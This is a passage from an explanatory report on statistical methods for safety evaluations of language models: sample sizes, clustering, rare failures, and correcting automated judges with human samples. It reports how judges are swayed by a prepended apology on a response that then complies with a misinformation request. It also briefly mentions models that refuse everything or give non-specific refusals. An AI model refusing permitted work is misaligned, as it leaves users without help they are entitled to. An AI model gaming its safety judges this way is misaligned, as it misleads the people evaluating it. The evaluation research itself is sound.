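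In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test was so conservative that they recommend never using it. The approximate test often exceeded the intended 5% rate of false alarms, but never went above 5.4%. The "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, stayed below 5% in every scenario. For 15 wins and 6 losses, it gives p = 0.052.

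Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the usual interval in small studies. That interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the bell curve when samples are large. In their simulated tests of a single model with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They found similar problems when comparing two models on the same questions, and recommend Bayesian methods, which start from a stated assumption about which results are plausible. If every mixture of wins, ties and losses is equally plausible beforehand, the 50-prompt result implies a 97.4% probability that the safety-tuned model's true win rate exceeds its true loss rate. The corresponding 95% interval for the difference just includes zero.

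These methods disagree much less than they appear to. A 15 to 6 split is moderately good evidence under all of them, and it would be silly to call a model safer at p = 0.0495 but not at p = 0.052. Researchers should choose a method before seeing the votes, and the mid-p test is a sensible choice for a small study. Under any of these methods, the result from 50 prompts is consistent with a lead of anywhere from almost zero to about 35 points.

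### How many prompts does a study need?

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Miller's sample-size formula, applied to votes scored +1, 0 and −1, is

*n* = 7.85 × (*u* − *d*²) ÷ *d*²

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *u* is the share of prompts that aren't ties, and *d* is the true net safety difference. The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. With 42% untied prompts, detecting a difference of 18 points requires 94 prompts, and detecting a difference of 9 points requires 399. A more exact version for McNemar's test gives 100 and 405. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

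This table shows the chance of a significant result with the approximate test, again with 42% untied prompts.

| Prompts | True difference of 18 points | True difference of 9 points | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 16% | 25 points |
| 100 | 80% | 28% | 18 points |
| 200 | 98% | 50% | 13 points |
| 400 | Over 99% | 80% | 9 points |

A study with 50 prompts would miss a real 9-point improvement about five times out of six. A finding of "no significant difference" in such a study is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally safe.

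The required sample also depends on the share of ties. An 18-point lead takes about 41 prompts to detect if every 100 prompts produce 19 wins, 1 loss and 80 ties, but about 210 if they produce 54 wins, 36 losses and 10 ties. In the second case, wins and losses offset each other far more often, which makes it harder to tell which model is ahead. Researchers can estimate the share of ties from a pilot study, or calculate the sample size for several plausible shares.

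Small studies also tend to exaggerate the differences they find. Suppose the true difference is 9 points and a study has 50 prompts, 21 of them untied. To pass the sign test, the safety-tuned model needs at least 16 wins to 5 losses, a lead of 22 points. Every such study that finds a significant improvement will therefore report more than twice the true difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example. One model is truly 2 points more accurate than another, and the two agree on 90% of questions. A test with 500 questions has only about 25% power, and its significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1.

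Card and colleagues also examined 117 comparisons based on human ratings of generated text, taken from papers at a 2019 conference. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. The most common design had three ratings per item. Simulations based on several large datasets suggested that 100 items with three raters would usually be too few to detect a difference between models smaller than a fifth of the rating scale. Side-by-side votes behave differently from ratings, so that threshold doesn't apply to them directly, but the table above gives no more reason to think 100 prompts are enough.

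Even much larger studies often can't distinguish between similar systems. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) analysed 4,004 comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft, each with about 600 human judgements per system. For most of the ten language pairs with the most comparisons, fewer than half of the comparisons showed a significant difference.

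Testing the votes repeatedly while adding prompts, and stopping once the result is significant, raises the chance of a false alarm. Someone who runs the approximate test after every 20 prompts, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm by the hundredth prompt. Wei and colleagues recommend planning a few early tests in advance and using a stricter threshold for each. In their data, this required 18% fewer judgements with no loss of power.

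### Three votes on one prompt

If three annotators judged each of the 50 prompts and always agreed, their 150 votes would include 45 wins, 87 ties and 18 losses. Running the sign test on these votes would lower p from 0.078 to about 0.001, but researchers would have learned nothing more about how the models would do on other prompts.

Votes on the same prompt usually agree more often than votes on different prompts, so three of them contain less information than three votes on separate prompts. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, uses a standard formula from survey research to measure the loss. If *m* is the number of votes per prompt and ρ is the correlation between votes on the same prompt, then

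equivalent independent votes = total votes ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

For 100 prompts with three votes each, the effective sample size is 300 if votes on the same prompt are unrelated, 150 if their correlation is 0.5, and 100 if they always agree.

The simplest way to group errors by prompt is to average the votes on each prompt, so that two wins and a tie become a score of 0.67. The researchers then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages, as if each prompt had one vote. Miller gives a "clustered" formula for groups of different sizes, which produces essentially the same result when every prompt has the same number of votes. For the sign test, researchers can use the majority verdict on each prompt.

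Grouping matters less when the lead is large. In the dialogue study by Meade and colleagues, the model with example replies led by about 62 points on 150 prompts. That lead is convincing whether the three votes on each prompt were unrelated, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points, or always identical, which gives about 10.

Several responses to one prompt form a group too. In a 198-question example from Miller, taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. This is worthwhile if a computer marks the answers. If people have to read them, the same effort is better spent on one answer from each model to 1,980 different questions, which by the same formula would reduce the smallest detectable difference to about 4 points.

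Prompts can also be near-copies of one another. Qiu tested a small model on school maths problems made from templates, in which only details such as names and numbers change. When the 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one sample to the next. When they came from ten templates with ten versions each, it varied by 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. A safety test could have the same problem if it disguises each of ten harmful requests in ten ways, or translates the same prompts into several languages. Miller reports that on a maths test with 250 questions in ten languages, the standard error was 1.9 times as large after grouping the translations, so the 2,500 questions were worth only about 700 independent ones.

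### The same three people on every prompt

Averaging by prompt doesn't remove the influence of the annotators. If the same three people judge everything and two of them like the safety-tuned model's manner, that preference will affect the results for every prompt.

In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had 60 people rate summaries written by several systems. They estimated how much the raters differed in harshness and in which systems they preferred, then simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good. With 100 documents and three ratings per summary, standard tests should have detected a difference that didn't exist 5% of the time. The actual rate was about 40% when the same three people rated everything, and about 8% with 60 people.

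Their solution is to divide the work into blocks. In their study, a different team of three people judged each set of five documents, so averaging within sets gave 20 independent results. A safety study with 100 prompts could do the same. Researchers can also use a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between prompts and between annotators together. But with only three annotators, researchers can report what those three people judged, but cannot reliably calculate what a fourth would have thought.

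For comparing systems, Steen and Markert also found it better to collect one judgement on each of many items than several on each of a few. If votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, one vote on each of 300 prompts gives twice the effective sample size of three votes on each of 100, for the same amount of reading. But with only one vote per prompt, nobody can measure agreement between annotators. A good compromise is to collect one vote on most prompts and three or more on a random subset, with enough annotators that no one person has much influence.

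### Splitting the results

Researchers often want to know whether a model is safer in every language or for every type of harm, but dividing the prompts this way leaves less evidence about each one. If 100 prompts cover four types of harm equally, each type has 25 prompts, of which about ten will be untied. To pass the sign test on ten untied prompts, a model has to win at least nine.

Differences between groups are even harder to establish. Suppose that with 50 prompts in each language, a safety-tuned model is 30 points ahead in English and 10 points ahead in Chinese. The gap between the two leads is 20 points with a margin of error of about 24, so the safety training may work equally well in both languages. A paper might still report that it works only in English, because only the English lead is significant.

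In the SEDATE study, for example, the result was nine prompts out of ten for Italian and five out of ten for Chinese. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives p = 0.14 for that gap, without correcting for the choice of two languages out of seven.

Researchers should still publish the counts for each group. If one language or type of harm is especially important, they should choose it in advance and include enough prompts to draw a separate conclusion about it. Otherwise, the breakdown is mainly useful for deciding what to test next.

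### Rare but severe failures

Suppose annotators check the safety-tuned model's responses to 50 prompts and find none unsafe. If the true rate of unsafe responses to such prompts were 6%, the chance of finding none would still be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. With 100 prompts, a true rate of 3% would give about the same chance. Medical researchers use this reasoning when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. Under the rule of three, described in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, the upper 95% limit on the side effect's rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of people studied, provided there are more than about 30.

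| Responses checked, none unsafe | Upper 95% limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The usual approximate interval is useless when no responses are unsafe. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the scores then don't vary, so the interval shrinks to zero width and implies certainty that the model never fails.

The rule of three works within subgroups too, but the limit rises quickly as the subgroup gets smaller. If annotators find no unsafe responses to ten prompts in one language, the exact limit is 26%. The rule also assumes that annotators notice every unsafe response. If they catch only four in five, finding none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 7.5%. The limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample, and someone determined to misuse the model will look for prompts that produce unsafe responses.

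A win rate provides no such limit. A model could win on 60 prompts by giving better advice about ladders and lose on one by giving working instructions for a nerve agent, and that loss would count the same as a loss for not mentioning a light switch. Absolute ratings should therefore include a separate category for severe harm, and researchers should describe every severe case individually.

Showing that safety training has made a rare failure rarer takes far more prompts than showing that a model usually gives the safer response. Suppose training reduces the rate of severe failures from 2% to 1%. By the formula above, detecting this reduction with 80% power would take about 800 to 2,300 prompts, depending on how often the two models fail on the same prompts. A small human study can't detect it, so researchers have to search for such failures deliberately, with experts or automated attacks.

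### Thirty prompts per model

The small human study in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) used ratings instead of side-by-side votes, but its sample size was typical. The paper presents Self-MOA, a method in which a small language model learns from automatically generated attacks and automated safety scores instead of human labels. The researchers removed the safety training from four small models. They then trained one version of each model with Self-MOA and another on about 70,000 examples from the human-labelled dataset PKU-RLHF.

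For each model, the researchers drew five prompts from each of six safety benchmarks, 30 in all, and collected a response from each of the three versions. Four annotators with two to three years' experience of AI safety evaluation divided the responses among themselves, so only one person scored each response. The table shows the average safety scores, from least safe to a maximum of 5.

| Model | Safety training removed | Human-labelled data | Self-MOA | Self-MOA minus human-labelled |
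|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2.10 | 2.13 | 3.20 | +1.07 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.97 | 3.67 | 3.30 | −0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 2.43 | 3.37 | 3.83 | +0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.77 | 3.80 | 3.67 | −0.13 |
| **Average** | **2.57** | **3.24** | **3.50** | **+0.26** |

According to the paper, the manual evaluation confirms Self-MOA's superiority, with safety 7.94% and helpfulness 2.67% better than training on the human-labelled data. The 7.94% is the gap of 0.26 points divided by 3.24. Percentages like this depend on where the scale starts, and the paper describes its scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 0 to 5 in another. If the scores ran from 1 to 5, relabelling them 0 to 4 would turn the same gap into 11.5%.

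Self-MOA was ahead on two models and behind on the other two. Its average advantage comes entirely from Gemma 2, which gained almost nothing from the human-labelled data. Without Gemma 2, the averages are 3.60 for Self-MOA and 3.61 for the human-labelled data.

The paper gives neither error bars for these scores nor the variation between prompts, so readers can't calculate a standard error for each model. They can instead treat the four models as four independent results, which is the right approach for a claim about small models in general. The average gap of 0.26 then has a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 1.3, which is too wide to show that either kind of training is better. The interval also doesn't show that Self-MOA matches human-labelled data, because it includes differences of nearly a point in the other direction.

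The comparison with the versions whose safety training had been removed is much more convincing. Self-MOA scored higher on all four models, by 0.93 points on average, with an interval from about 0.2 to 1.7, though this calculation is rough because it uses only four results. The human study therefore supports the claim that Self-MOA makes an unsafe small model safer. The claim that it beats training on human labels depends on the paper's automated tests, where Self-MOA was 17.1% safer on several hundred attack prompts.

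Each response got only one rating, so the study also can't show how much the annotators agreed. Having all four rate every response would have shown this, but it would have quadrupled the reading without adding any prompts. For the human study to settle which training was better, the researchers would have needed more prompts and more models.

### What a paper should report

Readers often can't do calculations like these because papers leave out basic facts about the design. Among the comparisons that Card and colleagues examined, 34% didn't state the number of ratings per item and 28% didn't state the number of annotators. Steen and Markert found that only 26 of 95 human evaluations of summaries described their design in full. A paper with a side-by-side safety study should report:

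- the numbers of wins, ties and losses, overall and for each type of prompt
- the number of prompts, where they came from, and which are variants or translations of one another
- the number of votes per prompt, the total number of annotators, and how many prompts each person judged
- the net safety difference with a 95% interval, the name of any test, and how the calculation grouped votes by prompt
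- how the researchers chose the sample size, what difference it could detect, and whether they looked at the votes early
- the number of unsafe responses from each model and their severity, with an upper limit where the number is zero
- every vote, with anonymous prompt and annotator numbers

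## Can a small human sample validate an automated judge?

Suppose an automated judge compares thousands of pairs of responses and people check a few dozen of its verdicts. The check shows roughly how often the judge agrees with those people on similar prompts, but a win rate also depends on which model the judge's mistakes favour.

Suppose people compare a safety-tuned model with its baseline on 100 prompts and find the models equally safe overall. Two automated judges each disagree with people on 20 of those prompts, always by picking a winner where people saw a tie.

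| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Net safety difference | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | – |
| Judge 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 80% |
| Judge 2 | 40 | 40 | 20 | +20 points | 80% |

The two judges do equally well on the check. Judge 1's mistakes cancel out, but judge 2's give a 20-point lead to a model that is no safer. Running judge 2 on another 10,000 prompts would only make the false lead look more certain.

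In an example with real data from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics. Their average score agreed well with trained human raters on 30 essays per topic (kappa 0.66). A standard test of the automated scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The discrepancy arose because the models scored essays on one topic about 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale.

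Better agreement doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges using a five-point scale, false alarms were most common when agreement statistics were between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because random errors obscure a consistent bias, so when a judge makes few of them, its bias is easier to mistake for a real difference. For labels with only two options, such as safe and unsafe, a higher kappa did reduce false alarms, but the false-alarm rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

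Researchers can't infer from earlier work whether a judge will be too strict or too lenient. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, people checked 152 of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with 98.2% of its "safe" labels, but GPT-4o was stricter than they were about what counted as unsafe. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), however, pairs of students rated three small models' responses to 984 prompts and found more of them harmful than GPT-4o or either of two other judges did. A judge that is too strict will tend to favour a model that refuses everything, since a flat refusal contains nothing to label unsafe.

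### The check on SHARD

Manoranjan and colleagues used Google's Gemma 4 to compare the responses from their SHARD method with the original ones. Their first experiment alone covered seven models and 4,206 prompts, which produced about 29,000 pairs for Gemma to judge for helpfulness and harmlessness. Three crowdworkers judged 50 pairs.

| | Judge agreed with human majority | 95% interval | Crowdworkers' kappa |
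|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 75.5% (37 of 49) | 62–85% | 0.48 |
| Harmlessness | 81.6% (40 of 49) | 69–90% | Apparently 0.4 or lower |

(The counts and intervals follow from the published percentages. The paper marks kappas above 0.4, and harmlessness has no mark.)

The judge appears to do better on harmlessness, but a program that always answered "tie" would have agreed with people about as often. On this question, the judge called a tie on about 97% of pairs in the dataset that supplied the 50 prompts, so it probably chose a winner only once or twice in the sample.

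In most of the nine disagreements, then, the majority of people probably saw a difference in harm where the judge saw none. If all nine majorities favoured the same side, people found SHARD either safer or less safe than the original responses by about 18 percentage points. The paper doesn't report which side the majorities favoured, although one of its main claims is that SHARD preserves safety. Publishing the human win, tie and loss counts beside the judge's would have shown this for these 50 prompts.

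The researchers also tried two other judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5, on four of the models. Both agreed with Gemma on at least 94.8% of harmlessness verdicts, so the ties are not peculiar to Gemma, but all three judges can miss the same harm. Atil and colleagues found that large models ranked responses by harmfulness similarly, with overlap scores of 0.70 to 0.79 out of 1 between models but only 0.53 to 0.60 between the models and the students.

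The extra judges are more informative about helpfulness. The researchers had also used Gemma to select SHARD's training data, keeping only the rewritten answers that it rated more helpful than the originals. A model trained on those answers may learn to produce whatever Gemma rates highly, and Gemma's mistakes would then favour it. The other two judges, which weren't used in the selection, agreed with Gemma on 74% to 92% of helpfulness verdicts. Most of their disagreements with Gemma were about whether to call a tie, so the gain in helpfulness is probably not due to Gemma's bias alone.

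### Apologies, position and length

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), both at Cohere, ran the most thorough test of automated judges on safety comparisons. In *Safer or Luckier?*, they gave 11 judges 2,303 pairs of responses that trained annotators had already compared. The judges matched the human verdict on 62% to 71% of pairs overall. Agreement was 66% to 78% on child sexual abuse material but only 47% to 59% on self-harm.

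Some of the disagreement between the judges and the annotators may come from their different instructions. The researchers told the judges to call a tie when two responses were equally safe, but encouraged the annotators to pick the higher-quality one unless the responses were very similar. A judge and an annotator could therefore disagree even if both followed their instructions correctly.

The researchers then tested whether features unrelated to safety changed the verdicts. In one test, each judge compared a response with a copy that had one superficial change, so the correct answer was always a tie. One change was to add "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" at the start. In their example, the model apologises and then writes the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real.

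In a second test, the judges compared responses from two models, and the researchers made the change to every response from one of them. The table shows the range of results across the 11 judges, in percentage points. Positive numbers are results in favour of the changed response or, for position, the response shown first.

| Change | Lead over an otherwise identical copy | Shift in a model's win rate |
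|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Position | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |
| Invented source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording, same meaning | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Closing offer of more help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |

Nine of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic copy by at least 39 points. Extra length made almost no difference to win rates, though people often suspect it of swaying automated judges.

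Researchers can cancel out position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. A bias towards apologies is harder to remove because the apology is part of the response, and one model may apologise far more than the other. When refusals usually began with "I'm sorry", this bias would have favoured whichever model refused more, which was often the safety-tuned one. Models from early 2026 rarely apologise, as the section on appropriateness described, so the same judge might now favour an older baseline.

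Checking agreement with people would not have revealed the bias toward apologies. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement of any single judge, at 71%, and preferred the apologetic copies by 66 points. Command R+ tied for the lowest agreement, at 62%, and was almost unaffected by apologies. If most of the safe responses in a sample begin with an apology, a judge that detects only apologies will agree with people most of the time.

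These tests exaggerate the effect on an ordinary study, because few real responses apologise and then comply in full, while the researchers added the apology to every response from one model. The judges also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less easily misled. But anyone using a judge can easily run the identical-copy test on it, since the right answer is always a tie, so nobody has to label the responses.

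### Juries, and Cohere's rule for equally safe responses

A jury of models that decides by majority vote can cancel out some individual biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built one from Command R+, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two tended to favour responses in opposite positions. This jury agreed with people on 70% of pairs and was less easily swayed than most single judges, but apologies and the position of responses still affected its decisions.

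In 2025, Cohere assessed possible judges for their resistance to such features, then used a jury to compare its Command A model with competitors. The jury agreed with human annotators on 77.7% of relative safety comparisons, with a kappa of 0.55.

When two responses were equally safe, Cohere gave the win to the higher-quality one, so a "safety win" may reflect a difference in quality rather than safety. If the jury applied this rule to the earlier example of 30 safety wins, 58 ties and 12 losses, the reported win rate could be between 30% and 88%, depending on which model wrote better answers to the 58 tied prompts.

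In Cohere's results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave safe responses 80.0% of the time and Command A 70.4%, yet Claude won only 26.4% of its "relative safety" comparisons with Command A. The two safety rates imply that both responses were safe on at least half of the prompts, and quality could have decided most of those comparisons. Cohere explains that Command A engages with sensitive topics where Claude often gives a non-specific refusal. That may be a good reason to prefer Command A, but it concerns usefulness or appropriateness rather than safety.

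The rule also affects the jury's 77.7% agreement. With a kappa of 0.55, this figure implies chance agreement of about 50%, as expected from a choice between two responses with very few ties. Some of the agreement must therefore be about which of two equally safe responses was better, so the 77.7% doesn't measure how often the jury identified the more dangerous response.

### Correcting the judge with a human sample

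Researchers can also use a human sample to estimate a judge's average error and subtract it. This is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the basic formula, which in words is:

corrected average = judge's average on the large set − judge's average error on the human sample

Suppose an automated judge compares a safety-tuned model with another model on 2,000 prompts. The safety-tuned model wins 40% of the comparisons and loses 13%, a lead of 27 points. People and the judge both compare the models on another 100 prompts, drawn at random from the same source. People give the safety-tuned model 30 wins, 58 ties and 12 losses, a lead of 18 points.

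The judge agrees with people on 80 of these 100 prompts. On 16 it rates the safety-tuned model one step higher than they do, for example by calling a tie a win, and on 4 it rates that model one step lower. Its average error is (16 − 4) ÷ 100, or 12 points in that model's favour. The corrected lead is 27 − 12 = 15 points.

The standard error combines the variance of the judge's verdicts, 0.457, with the variance of its errors, 0.186, both calculated as in the previous section. It is √(0.457 ÷ 2,000 + 0.186 ÷ 100) = 0.046, which gives a margin of about 9 points.

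| Method | Lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 prompts | 27 points | 24 to 30 |
| People alone, 100 prompts | 18 points | 6 to 30 |
| Judge corrected with the human sample | 15 points | 6 to 24 |

The judge's own interval is narrow because it leaves out the possibility that the judge is biased. Researchers can't just subtract 12 points and keep the 3-point margin, because the 12 is itself an estimate from 100 prompts. The corrected result is still more precise than the human votes alone. People would have had to judge about 186 prompts to match it.

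A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. In this example, the estimated lead would be 16 points with a margin of about 8, as precise as an estimate from about 240 human verdicts.

For absolute labels such as safe and unsafe, researchers can use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing. It uses the human sample to estimate how often the judge correctly identifies safe and unsafe responses, then adjusts the judge's results for its errors to estimate the true rate. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this estimator in large samples, and it also did better in their simulations.

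### When the correction gains little

The gain depends mainly on how closely the judge's scores follow people's from prompt to prompt. Arawjo gives this formula:

equivalent human verdicts = *n* ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of prompts that people judged, *N* is the total number of prompts, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. With 50 human verdicts and 2,000 prompts in total, PPI++ gives roughly these results:

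| ρ² | Equivalent human verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62 |
| 0.4 | 82 |
| 0.6 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 227 |

Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 (a kappa of about 0.6) and considers a judge below 0.2 (a kappa of about 0.43) too poor to use. At 0.4, combining 50 human verdicts with the automated ones is as informative as having 82 human verdicts alone. A study like those in the previous section could then reliably detect a lead of about 20 points, rather than about 25. Even an unlimited number of automated verdicts would raise the 82 only to 83. With 30 human verdicts and 300 automated ones, the gain is equivalent to about 17 human verdicts, so it may be simpler to have people judge 17 more prompts.

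The SHARD harmlessness results are close to the worst case. A judge that calls nearly every pair a tie gives almost the same score to every prompt, so its scores can't vary with people's. The corrected estimate would be little more than the result from the 50 human comparisons, even if the judge scored many thousands of pairs.

The correction also has to come from the same pair of models, since a judge may favour one model's style. If researchers spread 50 human checks evenly over seven models, each model gets about seven, which is too few to correct the judge's scores for any of them. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, with an absolute minimum of 15.

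The sample that people judge must also be random. Sending them only the pairs that were difficult for the judge would make its average error look larger than it is. Most versions of the method assume that earlier votes don't influence which pairs people see next, though *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for rankings that doesn't need this assumption. If researchers improve the judge's instructions after studying its disagreements with people, they need new human labels for the correction, because the judge will do unusually well on the old ones.

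Perfect agreement in a small sample is also a problem, because the formula then treats the judge as error-free. A judge that matches people on all 50 prompts could still, by the rule of three, disagree with them on up to 6% of prompts. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to each condition, one in each direction, and telling readers about them. Even so, 50 ordinary prompts are unlikely to show whether the judge misses rare but severe failures, because the sample may not contain any.

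The correction also treats people's verdicts as correct. If the judge flags a dangerous step in a long answer and all three crowdworkers miss it, the formula counts the judge's verdict as an error.
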